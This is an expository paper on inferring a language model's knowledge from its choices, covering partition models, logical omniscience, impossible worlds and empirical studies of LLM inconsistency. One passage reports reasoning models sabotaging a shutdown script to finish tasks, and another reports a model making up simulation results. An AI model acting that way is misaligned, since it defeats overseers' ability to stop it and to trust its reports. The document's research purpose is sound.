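# Inferring what a language model knows from logically inconsistent choices: algorithmic knowledge, awareness and impossible worlds

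## How can choices reveal what an agent knows, and where does the standard model fail?

Economists and logicians infer what an agent knows from its choices when they cannot look inside the agent or do not trust its reports about itself. If a person takes an umbrella after hearing one forecast and leaves it at home after hearing another, the person learned something about the weather from the forecasts, and an observer can work out roughly what. Observers can apply the same method to a large language model, a text-trained program that answers questions and increasingly acts for its users, because its choices also change with the information in the prompt.

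The standard formal tool is the partition model, in which information divides the possible states of the world into cells and the agent knows whatever is true throughout the cell containing the actual state. The agent therefore knows every logical consequence of what it knows, a property called deductive closure. It also knows all logical truths, and the two properties together are called logical omniscience. No person is logically omniscient, and language models often choose as if they aren't either. Three kinds of model try to avoid logical omniscience: one equates knowledge with the output of an algorithm, one limits the sentences the agent can consider, and one lets the agent treat logically impossible situations as possible. Judging them requires understanding how the standard model is used to infer knowledge from choices and which of its assumptions leads to logical omniscience.

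### States, acts and cells

A state describes a way the world might be, in every detail relevant to the problem. The set of all states, Ω, is assumed to be finite. An event is a set of states, so "it rains" is the set of states in which it rains. An act assigns a payoff to every state. For example, a ten-dollar bet on rain is the act that pays ten dollars in the rainy states and nothing in the others. The statistician Leonard Savage built decision theory on these concepts in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), and most later work still uses them.

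Information enters through a function P. For each state ω, P(ω) is the set of states that the agent cannot rule out when ω is the true one. In the partition model these sets are cells: every state lies in exactly one, and P(ω) is the cell that contains ω. (Game theorists often call such a cell an information set. In what follows an information set is the collection of sentences that the agent receives before it chooses, and an information structure is a formal description of what the agent can tell apart after each of them.)

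The agent knows an event E at ω when E holds in every state it cannot rule out. Collecting the states where this happens gives the knowledge operator:

K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E}

Knowledge in this model is deductively closed. Suppose the agent knows E and knows F at ω. Then P(ω) lies inside both E and F, so it lies inside E ∩ F, and the agent knows E ∩ F. The converse also holds, so K(E) ∩ K(F) = K(E ∩ F). For implication, "E implies F" is itself an event, ¬E ∪ F, the states that are outside E or inside F. If the agent knows both E and ¬E ∪ F, then P(ω) lies inside E ∩ (¬E ∪ F) = E ∩ F, and therefore inside F, so the agent knows F. The agent also knows every logical truth, because a logical truth holds in every state. As an event it is Ω, and P(ω) ⊆ Ω for any P.

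The same thing happens when knowledge attaches to sentences. Halpern and Pucella's *Dealing With Logical Omniscience* defines an agent as knowing a sentence φ when φ is true in all the worlds the agent considers possible. The formula (Kφ ∧ K(φ ⇒ ψ)) ⇒ Kψ then holds in every such structure, and if φ is valid, so is Kφ. Such an agent knows the prime factors of any large composite number it sees. This is a problem for studying encryption, where security often depends on an adversary being unable to find those factors.

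### Reading a partition off a few bets

Let a file lie in drawer a, b or c, with equal odds. The agent receives some private information about where it is, and the observer does not know what kind. The observer then offers three separate choices. In each one the agent can have a sure $1 or a ticket that pays $10 if the file is in the named drawer. The agent cares only about expected money. Suppose the choices come out like this:

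| The file is in | Ticket on a, or $1 | Ticket on b, or $1 | Ticket on c, or $1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | ticket | $1 | $1 |
| b | $1 | ticket | ticket |
| c | $1 | ticket | ticket |

When the file is in b, the agent wants the tickets on b and c but not the one on a. So it has ruled out only a, and each of the two tickets is worth $5 to it. Reading each row this way gives P(a) = {a} and P(b) = P(c) = {b, c}. These sets form a partition, and the agent evidently learns whether the file is in a and nothing more. The partition determines the operator K. For instance, K({a, b}) = {a}, because the agent knows "the file is in a or b" only when it knows that the file is in a.

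This table is a simple example of state-dependent choice data, which record an agent's choices separately for each true state. In general, each entry is a frequency, because agents do not always make the same choice in the same state.

### Belief as indifference

The $1 in the example works as a threshold because the drawers start with equal odds, so any drawer the agent hasn't ruled out has a probability of at least a third. An agent that gave some drawer a one-in-twenty chance would turn down the ticket for that drawer and appear to have ruled it out.

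Morris (1996), in *The logic of belief and belief change*, defines belief without a threshold. Savage had shown how to deduce an agent's probabilities from its preferences, provided the preferences are consistent enough, and Morris extended the approach to the logical properties of belief. Let the agent have one preference ranking over acts for each true state ω. The agent believes E at ω if, under its ranking at ω, it is indifferent between every two acts that give the same payoff at each state in E, however much they differ elsewhere. In the drawer example, when the file is in a, the agent does not mind if its ticket on a also carries a thousand-dollar penalty for drawer b, but it minds a great deal when the file is in b.

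This definition does not use probabilities, and Asheim and Søvik (2003), in *The semantics of preference-based belief operators*, credit Morris with observing that they are unnecessary. Morris (1994), in *Alternative Notions of Knowledge*, noted that for an ordinary expected-utility agent with finitely many states, this definition agrees with the probabilistic one, in which the agent knows an event when it gives the event probability one. The two definitions can differ for other agents. Some agents rank acts by one set of probabilities and use a second set only to break ties, and it is open to question whether such an agent knows an event that only the first set makes certain.

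*Deriving Belief Operators from Preferences* (Asheim, 2000) writes the operator as K(E) = {ω : κ(ω) ⊆ E}, where κ(ω) is the set of states whose payoffs matter to the agent at ω. This has the same form as before, with κ in place of P, so the same closure properties follow by the same proofs. Closure under conjunction can also be proved from preferences alone. Suppose the agent believes E and believes F, and let f and h be any two acts that agree on E ∩ F. Let m be the act that copies f inside E and h outside it. Acts f and m agree on E, so the agent is indifferent between them. Acts m and h differ only at states inside E but outside F, so they agree on F, and the agent is indifferent between them too. If indifference is transitive, the agent is also indifferent between f and h, and therefore believes E ∩ F.

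Transitivity, an ordinary assumption about preferences, therefore takes the agent from two beliefs to belief in their conjunction. The other closure properties do not even need this assumption. If F contains E, then two acts that agree on F also agree on E, so belief in E implies belief in F by definition alone. If two sentences are true in exactly the same states, they pick out the same event, and no pattern of bets could reveal belief in one without the other, because the definition applies to events rather than sentences.

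Truth and introspection are different, because they are conditions on preferences that an agent might violate. An agent can be indifferent to the payoff in the true state, and then it believes something false. Schipper (2011), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, restates Morris's condition for ruling this out, which is that at every state ω, the payoff at ω must affect some choice. Introspection (knowing what one knows and what one does not know) corresponds to two further conditions. Together they require that if ω′ is possible for the agent at ω, exactly the same states are possible at ω′ as at ω. When all these conditions hold, the sets κ(ω) form a partition. In the drawer table, this means that each row includes a ticket on its own drawer, and rows b and c match.

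Schipper acknowledges that such conditions are hard to check. An experimenter would need to observe the agent's choices in many states of mind, including some in which the agent has not yet thought of a possibility that an earlier question raised. People cannot choose to become unaware of a possibility again, so many axioms of this sort are testable only "in principle". This is less of an obstacle with a language model, because the experimenter can ask each question in a fresh conversation.

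### A box and a digit of the square root of two

Lipman (1999), in *Decision Theory without Logical Omniscience*, considers an agent who is unsure of a mathematical fact. The agent can choose either $100 or a box containing f(1) dollars. The agent can see the definition of f on a blackboard, where f(x) is 0 if the 10,000th digit of √2 is x, and 200 otherwise. Suppose the digit is not 1, so the box contains $200.

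Taking the box is a gamble for a person who has no idea what the digit is, but the standard model cannot represent it as one. The model describes taking the box as an act that pays nothing in states where f(1) = 0 and $200 in all others. Because states are logically consistent, f(1) = 0 in none of them, so in the model taking the box is the same act as receiving $200 for sure.

The example needs a larger sure payment before it can be used as a test. If all ten digits seem equally likely, the box is worth $180 on average, so an agent that cares only about expected money takes it over $100 without knowing anything about the digit. If the sure payment is $190, that agent takes the box when it knows the digit and the $190 when it is guessing.

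Lipman's general result needs a description of information that is finer than a set of states. This description starts with a collection Φ of sentences and a rule for which sets of them are consistent. A state is a consistent set to which no other sentence can be added without contradiction. For an information set I, let S(I) be the set of states in which every sentence in I is true. Two information sets I and I′ are logically equivalent if S(I) = S(I′). For example, if the only sentences are "p", "not p" and "p or not p", there are two states, one where p is true and one where it is false. An agent told "p" and an agent told both "p" and "p or not p" are left with the same single state, so the two information sets are logically equivalent.

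The agent ranks acts after each information set I. It is a standard expected-utility agent if there is one utility function u and one probability measure μ on the consistent states such that, after every I, it ranks acts by their expected utility conditional on S(I). Lipman shows in Proposition 1 that such an agent has the same preferences after any two logically equivalent information sets (with a minor exception for information that leaves the agent indifferent between all acts). If I and I′ are logically equivalent, then S(I) = S(I′), so every act has the same conditional expected utility after both.

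Lipman traces the problem to treating a piece of information as the event it logically corresponds to. This step comes before any probability enters, so neither Bayes' rule nor the adding up of utilities across states is responsible. In a 1967 passage that Lipman quotes, Savage conceded that the theory's postulates require a person to act on the logical implications of everything that person knows. Savage was inclined to think that any attempt to relax this requirement would end in paradox, but could not prove it. Lipman was more hopeful, and proved a representation theorem that adds inconsistent states to the agent's subjective picture.

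Let I be the description of the box and the definition of f, and let I′ be the same text plus the sentence "f(1) = 200". The extra sentence follows from the rest, so I and I′ are logically equivalent. By the proposition, an agent that takes the $190 after I and the box after I′ refutes the model. Both choices are needed because the first alone could come from a utility function that ranks $190 above $200, but an agent with that utility function would also take the $190 after I′.

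One pair of equivalent prompts is also enough to refute the standard model for a language model, if its choices reliably differ between them. This doesn't require estimating a utility function or a prior. Because a language model's answers can vary from one run to the next, the difference has to show in frequencies over many runs. It also has to reflect strict preference, since an indifferent agent may choose differently each time without violating any axiom. One simple check is to add a few cents to whichever option the agent rejected and see whether its choice stays the same.

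A defender of the model could include the wording of the prompt in the description of the state. The two prompts would then correspond to different events, and an agent may treat the choice of words as evidence. This defence has some force for ordinary pairs of prompts, because a speaker's phrasing often is evidence. It fails for the box, which pays $200 in every consistent state, whichever prompt arrived, as long as the agent accepts the description of the box as true. A payoff that depends on a mathematical fact is therefore a sharper test than one that depends on the weather.

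### Why loosening the partition does not help

The partition may be too strict for an agent that forgets things or misses signals. *Game Theory Without Partitions, and Applications to Speculation and Consensus* (Geanakoplos 2021, first circulated in 1989) relaxes it by letting P(ω) be any nonempty set of states. These sets can overlap, and P(ω) might not contain the true state ω. The agent takes what it perceives at face value and chooses the best action on that basis.

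Such agents make mistakes that an agent whose information forms a partition would not make. In one of Geanakoplos's examples there are three states, a, b and c, with probabilities 2/7, 3/7 and 2/7. A bet wins $1 in b and loses $1 in the other two. The states the agent considers possible are P(a) = {a, b} at a, P(b) = {b} at b and P(c) = {b, c} at c. At a and at c it thinks the odds of b are three to two, so it bets. At b it is certain of winning, so it bets there too. It therefore always bets and loses an average of a seventh of a dollar. An agent with no information would not have bet.

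This reasoning is bad, but it is still deductively closed. The earlier proofs used only K(E) = {ω : P(ω) ⊆ E} and did not need the sets P(ω) to form a partition. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (1998) state in *Standard State-Space Models Preclude Unawareness* that an operator K comes from some P, partitional or not, if and only if the agent knows Ω, knows whatever contains an event it knows, and knows a conjunction exactly when it knows both parts. All three conditions still hold when truth or introspection is dropped. Halpern and Pucella's closure axiom is sound in S5, which has truth and introspection; in KD45, which gives up truth but still forbids belief in a contradiction; and in K45, which also allows belief in a contradiction.

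A story that Dekel and colleagues adapt from Sherlock Holmes shows most clearly how little the extra freedom helps. The dog would have barked if a man had broken in, and the cat would have howled if a dog had. Neither animal made a sound, so nobody broke in, but Watson fails to see this. Let a be the state in which a man broke in, b the state in which a dog did, and c the state in which nobody did. The states Watson considers possible are P(a) = {a}, P(b) = {b} and P(c) = {a, b, c}. At c he does not know that a man broke in, and does not know that he does not know it, so introspection fails.

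At c, Watson does not know the premises he would need to infer {c}, so the model does not describe a missed inference, though it appears to. "The dog did not bark" is the event {b, c}, which he does not know because P(c) contains a. He also does not know {a, c}, the event that the cat did not howl. If he knew both, he would also know {c}, because knowledge in the model is closed under conjunction. The model can therefore describe only a Watson who never registered the silence, not one who noted it, wrote it down, and still could not draw the conclusion. A language model with all the premises in its prompt resembles the second Watson.

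Geanakoplos lists mathematical proof among the motives for dropping partitions. An agent who finds a proof knows that the theorem is true, while an agent who finds none does not thereby know that it is false. The model for this has two states, "the theorem is true" and "the theorem is false", with P(true) = {true} and P(false) = {true, false}. This would work if the two states were a horse winning and losing, since both are possible, but a theorem cannot be false, so the second state is logically impossible. An agent who has failed to prove a true theorem is therefore in the first state, and the example needs P(true) = {true, false}, which means the agent considers a logically inconsistent state possible.

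Dekel and colleagues trace the standard model's limits to two assumptions, whose names Fritz and Lederman also use. "Real states" means that every state in the model is a genuine possibility, so logical truths hold in all of them. "Event-sufficiency" means that whether the agent knows a sentence depends only on the set of states where the sentence is true. Together they imply that an agent who knows a sentence also knows every logically equivalent sentence, whatever P is. To avoid omniscience, a model has to give up at least one of these assumptions. Models that use algorithms or awareness give up event-sufficiency, since they let the agent respond to the sentence itself, while models with impossible worlds give up real states.

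### Identifiable and testable

Fitting a model of knowledge to choices can go wrong because several versions of the model may fit the data equally well, or because the model may fit any possible data.

A feature of a model is *identifiable* if the choice data determine it, either uniquely or up to a stated set of alternatives. Dekel and colleagues note that, given the whole operator K, one can recover a unique P by taking, for each ω, the intersection of all the events that the agent knows at ω. The drawer table also identifies the partition uniquely if the observer knows that the drawers start out equally likely. If the observer instead knows the partition but not the odds, the agent's wanting both tickets in row b shows only that its probability for b lies between one tenth and nine tenths, which identifies that probability up to an interval.

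A model is *testable* if it rules out some observable pattern of choices. The partition model rules out a drawer table in which the agent wants the tickets on a and b when the file is in a, but only the ticket on b when the file is in b. Those rows give P(a) = {a, b} and P(b) = {b}, which cannot be cells of the same partition because they overlap without being equal.

A model can pass the first standard and fail the second. Let P be any function that assigns a nonempty set of drawers to each drawer, as Geanakoplos allows, and keep the equal odds. Every possible drawer table with at least one ticket in each row then yields exactly one P, so no such table could count against the model. Refuting it requires a different kind of data, such as a pair of logically equivalent prompts. Giving up omniscience makes refutation harder, because omniscience is the assumption that made the standard model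 so easy to refute. Lipman acknowledged that an observer may never see enough of an agent's preferences, after enough different information sets, to test conclusively the weaker framework that allows for unrecognised equivalences.

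## Which inconsistent choices by language models are failures of deduction?

Suppose a language model takes the $190 when it sees only the definition of f, and takes the box when the prompt adds that f(1) = 200. It has apparently failed to work out a digit of √2. But it could make the same two choices for other reasons, and only a missed deduction is relevant to deductive closure. Researchers often report such inconsistencies under one name, whatever their cause. The survey *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026) classes the different answers that models give to logically equivalent prompts as a cognitive bias, alongside the effects of word order and of irrelevant numbers.

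| Cause | How it could produce the two choices | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling noise | The model takes the box in about half of its runs, whichever prompt it sees | Run each prompt many times, and compare the gap between prompts with the gap between runs of one prompt |
| Wordings that are not equivalent | One prompt leaves open whether the leading 1 of √2 counts as a digit | Have a prover check the equivalence, and add a rewording that leaves the logical form alone |
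| Unstable preferences | The model favours sure money after one prompt and larger sums after the other | Replace the box with $200 in plain view, under both prompts |
| A missing premise | The prompt cuts off half of the definition of f | Check that the conclusion follows from the prompt alone, and ask the model to repeat the premises |
| Failure to draw a consequence | The model has the whole definition and does not work out the digit | With the other controls in place, add the consequence and see whether the choice changes |

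A closure failure is therefore hard to show, because the model must have all the premises and its choices must still change when someone adds a sentence that follows from them. Incoherence is easier to find, because it requires only a set of answers that no single standard agent would give. Every closure failure makes a model incoherent, but many incoherent answers involve no failed deduction.

### Noise and wording

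If a model takes the box in nine runs out of ten, whatever the prompt, two runs will disagree with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18. An experimenter who ran many pairs of prompts once each would see reversals in about 18% of them, even though the prompt has no effect on how likely the model is to take the box.

*When Form Changes but Logic Doesn't* (2026) reports that the models it tested changed their answers on 21.1% to 37.5% of problems when the premises were restated in a logically equivalent form. This is about 20 percentage points above the baseline from random sampling alone, so most of the effect is not noise.

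Even a coherent model can vary its answers if a question is unclear or the model is indifferent between the outcomes. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues, 2026) used 175 short questions written to leave little room for either. Each model answered each question 20 times, and a judge model sorted the answers into positions that no single agent could sincerely hold together. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI averaged about 1.06 positions per question. Depending on the model, all 20 answers took the same position on 71% to 94% of the questions. The method deliberately ignores small discrepancies, so the results don't prove that these models are coherent, but they do suggest that ambiguity and indifference explain some of the inconsistency that other researchers have found.

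In one example, reasoning models sabotaged a shutdown script to finish their tasks, which looked like self-preservation. The behaviour largely disappeared once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority over the task. The original instructions could be read in two ways, and the models followed different readings in different runs.

Rewording a question can also change a model's answer even when the meaning stays the same. *Controlled Reformulation Testing for Logical Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) separates logical changes from stylistic ones in 350 families of equivalent questions. GPT-5.4-mini answered 98.9% of the base questions correctly but was consistent in only 60.3% of the families. Most models did best with changes to the passive voice, which alter a sentence's wording but not its logic. GPT-5.4-mini scored 26.3 points lower on the hardest logical change than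 on the passive voice. For o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, the gap was 1.7 points.

These two studies of equivalent questions come close to showing closure failures, because each question contains what the model needs to answer it and the studies between them control for noise and style. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues object that tests of this kind mix consistency with the ability to solve the task. For example, a model that solves every version of a problem is bound to be consistent. The objection is strong if the aim is to learn whether a model keeps its beliefs through a conversation, but weaker here, because the failure in question is being able to solve only one of two equivalent versions.

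### Choices that shift without any change in belief

In *LLM Agents Are Hypersensitive to Nudges*, Cherep, Maes and Singh (2025) had eight models play a game that psychologists had designed for people. The player chooses one of several baskets of prizes and can spend points to look inside them first. In half the games, the experimenters labelled one basket as the default. GPT-4o mini averaged about 143 points without the label and 180 with it, while people averaged 161 and 175. The newest OpenAI model tested was o3-mini.

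The default label changed no payoffs, so its effect might show that the models had no firm preferences. The models may instead have taken the label as a hint, which would have been sensible because the default was always the basket with the most prizes. Matched games without the label show how large its effect was, but not which explanation is right. Under either explanation, the models did not fail to deduce a consequence of what they knew.

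Indifference is easier to detect, because the experimenter can offer it as an option. Graham and colleagues describe earlier experiments that forced models to choose which nation's citizens to save. The choices appeared to reveal a ranking of nations, but when other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it in every comparison. Graham and colleagues also cite a test in which models at every level of capability preferred A to B, but often did not prefer A to B once A was improved. This kind of reversal can occur even when the choice is between two plainly stated sums of money, so an experimenter should rule it out before attributing a reversal to a failure to do the mathematics.

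### Premises that nobody wrote down

In everyday reasoning, conclusions rarely follow from the stated sentences alone. *Prove What You Can* (2026) uses an automated prover to check the individual steps that language models write when they reason from premises in English. The prover rejected 2.8% of the simplest steps, which infer q from p and "if p then q". It rejected 21.5% of steps that combined several inferences and 28.7% of steps that restated a sentence in supposedly equivalent words. Some rejected steps relied on background knowledge that the premises did not contain. Others left out a premise that the model had used in its reasoning. The rejection rate was about three times as high on the dataset with the most natural English as on the other two.

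Experimenters can make the same mistakes. A researcher who judges two prompts equivalent by intuition may be relying on an unstated fact, in which case a model may be right to treat them differently. A theorem prover can catch this before the experiment starts.

### Beliefs that do not match the bets

Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025), in *Incoherent Beliefs & Inconsistent Actions in Large Language Models*, tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In their first experiment they showed a model some of a patient's medical measurements, asked for a one-letter verdict on whether the patient had diabetes, and took the probability of each letter as the model's belief. They then revealed the remaining measurements and asked again. They also asked how likely those further measurements were if the patient did have diabetes, and if not. Bayes' rule combines these answers into the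 probability that the model should have reached:

p₂* = ℓ₁p₁ / (ℓ₁p₁ + ℓ₀(1 − p₁))

Here p₁ is the model's first probability, and ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the likelihoods of the new measurements with and without diabetes. The mean squared gap between p₂* and the model's second answer was 0.06 (a typical gap of about 24 percentage points) for Llama 3.1 8B, the most consistent model, and between 0.11 and 0.25 (about 33 to 50 points) for the others. Every model except GPT-4o also predicted the true diagnosis less well in its second answer than in its first, despite the extra information.

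This is a serious incoherence, but it doesn't show a closure failure. Nothing in the prompt determines the right probability for a particular patient, and the likelihoods were the model's answers to other questions, not premises given in the prompt. Pal and colleagues also acknowledge that some of the inconsistency may come from how they extracted the probabilities.

The second experiment used 366 questions from Metaculus, a forecasting site. Each model gave a probability for an event and, separately, bet on it at the site's odds. No model bet on the side its own probability favoured in more than 79% of its bets, and the GPT models often bet against that side in most cases.

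Two further checks narrow down the cause. When the event was a fair coin toss at lopsided odds, six of the seven models always bet on the right side, so those six could turn a probability into a bet. Each model also chose the same side about 85% to 90% of the time whether it was asked to maximise money or the logarithm of money, so the bets were not mostly noise.

The model most likely held one belief when it stated a probability and another when it bet. The betting prompt told it to form a new estimate, showed it the odds and let it reason before betting. Seeing the odds cannot alone explain the result, because a forecaster who trusts the market somewhat will move part of the way towards its price and bet less, but will never bet on the opposite side.

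Models do better when they act on a belief they have just stated. In *Steering the Herd* (2025), a model reported its probability that a product was good and then decided whether to buy it. It nearly always bought when the probability was above one half and declined otherwise. When the experimenters varied the price, the model's decisions followed it closely. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) finds that stated probabilities measure belief relatively well, especially in highly capable models.

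### Putting every premise in the prompt

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, tested updating in a way that isolates deduction. They invented small worlds of fictional proteins and told the model the starting probability of each protein class, the distribution of each attribute, how the available experiments worked and what the results had been, so the correct probabilities could be calculated from the prompt alone.

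Without reasoning, all five open models tested ended up giving the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than an ideal Bayesian agent did. With reasoning switched on, newer models came close to the exact answer, and Gemma 4 31B matched the ideal agent. The errors made without reasoning are failures to draw a consequence from the premises. Missing information can't explain them because the prompt contained every premise, and preferences can't explain them because the researchers asked only for probabilities.

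A harder version of the task had no exact formula and required simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro set up the problem correctly and recognised this, but it could not run a simulation and made up the results. When Filbry and colleagues let it execute Python code, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal agent, so its earlier failure came from lacking a means of calculation rather than from not knowing what to calculate.

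### Probabilities that do not add up

Zhu and Griffiths (2024), in *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, were among the first to check whether models' probability judgments obey the laws of probability, and found that they often broke them in ways that resemble human errors. A model that breaks these laws may still be reporting its beliefs accurately because, as *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out, a decision maker can sincerely hold beliefs that don't form a consistent probability distribution.

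Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, used 160 texts, each with three possible labels of which exactly one applies. For each label, they asked models whether it was the right one and, in a separate request, whether it was not. The two probabilities should add to 1. For Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, the sum differed from 1 by 0.064 on average. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, with its reasoning switched off, the average difference was 0.293 when the researchers took the probability from its first word, and 0.122 when the model wrote the probability as a number.

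Noise explains little of this. Judging by repeated runs of identical questions, it would make a perfectly coherent Jev miss by only about 0.013. Qwen looks especially incoherent on the first-word measure, where it rejected both a statement and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs. When it wrote its probabilities down, its more common error was to accept both, so at least one of the two measures misrepresents what the model believes. Li and colleagues also did not control for ordinary rewording, and an earlier audit of Jev had found that paraphrases moved its answers as much as negation did. Their results show incoherence, but wording or the method of measurement could have caused it.

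Whether the model can see its earlier answers matters a great deal. Filbry and colleagues looked for *Dutch books*, sets of bets that lose money whatever happens. An agent that gives probability 0.6 to one outcome and 0.5 to the only alternative will pay $1.10 for two tickets that together return $1. The researchers asked three models about future events and checked whether the probabilities of all outcomes added to 1, whether a broader event got at least as high a probability as a narrower one, and whether two descriptions of the same event got the same probability.

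When each question went into a separate conversation, almost every model violated almost every rule in more than half of the tests. In a single conversation, violations fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one test in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The models could apply the rules once they could see the numbers that the rules connected. Separate conversations prevent earlier answers from influencing later ones, but the model also can't use those answers as premises, so violations there are weak evidence of failed deduction.

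*Latent Coherence* (Potash, 2026) tests newer models on a harder rule, the law of total probability: P(X) = Σ P(z)P(X | z), where z runs over the possible values of something unknown. For example, the probability that a parcel is late is the sum, over all depots, of the probability that it came from that depot times the probability that a parcel from there is late. Potash put records in the prompt that determine all these probabilities exactly, and asked seven models 1,590 questions each. Some questions came in three wordings, to separate persistent errors from the effects of phrasing.

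GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 came closest to satisfying the law, missing by an average of 0.08 and 0.12 in log-odds, or about two and three percentage points for a probability near 50%. All the models had almost no trouble with simpler rules. Since the records contain everything needed to answer, errors that persist across wordings are good evidence that a model failed to draw a consequence, though these errors are small in the best models.

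### Invalid steps that a model can recognise

Formal proofs allow an even cleaner test, because a program can check every line. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, gave 24 models problems in propositional logic, the logic of "and", "or", "not" and "if". In one task, the model had to prove a goal that follows from given premises. Each line could state anything that followed from a few earlier lines, so the model had no complicated rules to remember. Gemini 3.1 Pro proved 72% of the 300 goals, GPT-5.2 proved 53%, and GPT-4o proved 1%.

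Many of the failed proofs contained elementary mistakes. For example, GPT-5.2 inferred A15 from "A16 or A15", which is invalid because A16 alone might be true. GPT-5.2 reliably rejected this inference and gave the counterexample when asked about it by itself. Arkoudas and Batzoglou then took one invalid step from each logically flawed proof by nine leading models, which gave between 58 and 161 steps per model. They asked each model whether each of its own steps was valid, and every model rejected all of them. The models rated the difficulty of these questions below 2 on average, on a scale from 1 to 5.

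The question included the premises of each step, a program had established that the step was invalid, and the task did not involve preferences. Strictly, though, an invalid step is the reverse of a closure failure, because the model accepts a conclusion that does not follow instead of missing one that does. An incomplete proof is a closure failure, because the premises in the prompt entail the goal and the model doesn't reach it. On one problem, GPT-5.2 said that a provable goal did not follow and gave a false counterexample.

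The invalid steps still conflict with the partition model, in which an agent always knows all logical truths. One such truth is that A15 does not follow from "A16 or A15", so an agent in that model could not know this in one conversation and act against it in another. The experiment does not show how repeatable each mistake is, because one proof per problem is not enough to distinguish a mistake the language model would make in every attempt from a random one.

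Arkoudas and Batzoglou summarise the conflict with the index 1 − log(1 + 5s)/log 6, where s is the share of a model's proofs that contain a step the model itself rejects. The index runs from 0.27 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.62 for GPT-5.2, and they interpret it as the probability that a proof agrees with the model's separate judgments. That interpretation overstates the problem, because the logarithm penalises small shares heavily. By their own counts, 54% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's proofs and 19% of GPT-5.2's contain a step the model rejects.

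Models can also miss an invalid step when they read it inside a whole proof. In another task, the researchers planted mistakes in 53 complete proofs and asked models to find the first bad line. GPT-5.2 had recognised all of its own errors in isolation, but it located only 64% of the planted ones. Proof length does not seem to be the reason, because it had little effect on the leading models' accuracy in this task.

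### What capability and reasoning change

More capable models make fewer of these errors. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (2024) reports that larger models tended to respect entailment somewhat better, although the most coherent Claude model, Claude 1.2, was an exception. In *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025) compared how far models shifted their probabilities with how far Bayes' rule required. The correlation between the two rose steadily with model size in five families of models with up to about 14 billion parameters, but even the best model made less than half of the required shift. Their measure uses probabilities from separate runs, so it tracks incoherence in general rather than closure failures specifically.

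Larger and newer models also did better on the tests that do isolate deduction. In the reformulation study, consistency was 60.3% for GPT-5.4-mini and 86.6% for the larger GPT-5.4. In the proof-writing task, scores for OpenAI's models rose from 1% for GPT-4o to 37% for GPT-5 and 53% for GPT-5.2.

By contrast, when Hägele and colleagues divided models' errors into a systematic part and a noisy part, they found that noise made up a growing share of the errors as models became larger and reasoned for longer. Graham and colleagues dispute this measure and report that most conventional measures of consistency show the opposite trend on the same data. Noise can also fall while its share of the errors grows, as when a model goes from 10 noisy errors out of 40 to 5 out of 10.

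Letting a model reason before it answers often improves consistency more than using a larger model does. Reasoning raised the consistency of GPT-5.4-mini from 60.3% to 85.4%, nearly the level of GPT-5.4 without reasoning. GPT-5.4 gained nothing overall from reasoning because it had trouble with questions about "all" and "some". With those questions removed, its consistency with reasoning was 97.7%.

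However, models that reason longer are not always more coherent. Potash's most coherent models used 400 to 500 reasoning tokens per answer, while three less coherent ones used 4,400 to 7,200. Comparing different models cannot show how much one model would gain from a larger *budget*, the amount of computation allowed before an answer. But the length of a model's reasoning also did not predict its coherence across rewordings of the same question.

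### How the same models can prove major theorems

Language models have proved major theorems, yet a model can still infer A15 from "A16 or A15". Checking proofs line by line explains much of how both are possible. Arkoudas and Batzoglou estimate that GPT-5.2 made about nine logical errors per thousand lines of proof. If errors occurred at random, a 1,000-line proof would be free of errors about once in 10,000 attempts. But if a proof checker tested each line and the model rewrote any that failed, the model would need to write only about 1,009 lines on average to finish. These figures are rough because real errors cluster in harder problems, but they show how a checker can make an error-prone model reliable.

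The recognition experiment suggests that a model could often do this checking itself, one step at a time. Arkoudas and Batzoglou note that a model that rejects its own mistakes has knowledge that a second pass or an outside verifier can use. A model whose mistakes agreed with its settled judgments would be harder to correct.

Checking individual lines does not help when the model lacks the central idea. The hardest proofs in the study required the model to notice a fact about the premises as a whole. Some of these problems encode a network in which every link is either on or off, and each node must have an odd or an even number of "on" links. Each link touches two nodes, so adding up the "on" links at every node must give an even total. If an odd number of nodes must have an odd count, the requirements cannot all be met, even though nothing looks wrong at any single node. Another family of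 problems also depends on a hidden counting argument, and every model solved fewer than 40% of those.

A research project can get past this obstacle by making many attempts. If one attempt in a thousand finds the right idea, there is a more than 99% chance that at least one of 5,000 independent attempts will succeed, and a checker will recognise the proof. One success is far short of deductive closure, which requires every consequence of the agent's information to be available whenever the agent chooses. If an experimenter offered the same model a bet on the theorem, with one attempt and no checker, the model would almost always have to choose without a proof.

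## What does it mean to know only what one can compute?

An agent that must bet on a theorem after one attempt at a proof can act only on what it works out in that attempt. In the most direct replacement for the partition model, an agent therefore knows a sentence if its own procedure for answering questions, run on the information it has, answers "yes". Halpern, Moses and Vardi formalized this definition in *Algorithmic Knowledge* (1994). They wanted to describe computer systems that must act on what they know, and a program can act only on facts it has computed.

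### Data and algorithm

In their model the agent's local state is a pair (A, ℓ). The data ℓ are the information it has received. A is its knowledge algorithm, which takes a sentence φ together with ℓ and always stops with "yes", "no" or "don't know". The answer "no" means that the agent does not know φ, not that φ is false. The agent has explicit knowledge of φ, written Xφ, when

A(φ, ℓ) = "yes"

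Implicit knowledge, Kφ, is knowledge as in the partition model, where each cell contains the states in which the agent has the same local state. An agent that has read the definition of f on the blackboard implicitly knows that the box contains $200. It knows this explicitly only if its algorithm answers "yes". If it takes the box over $190 exactly when it has explicit knowledge, its choice reveals whether the answer was "yes". It takes the $190 if the answer is "no" or "don't know", so its choices can't distinguish these two answers, and the definition of X doesn't distinguish them either.

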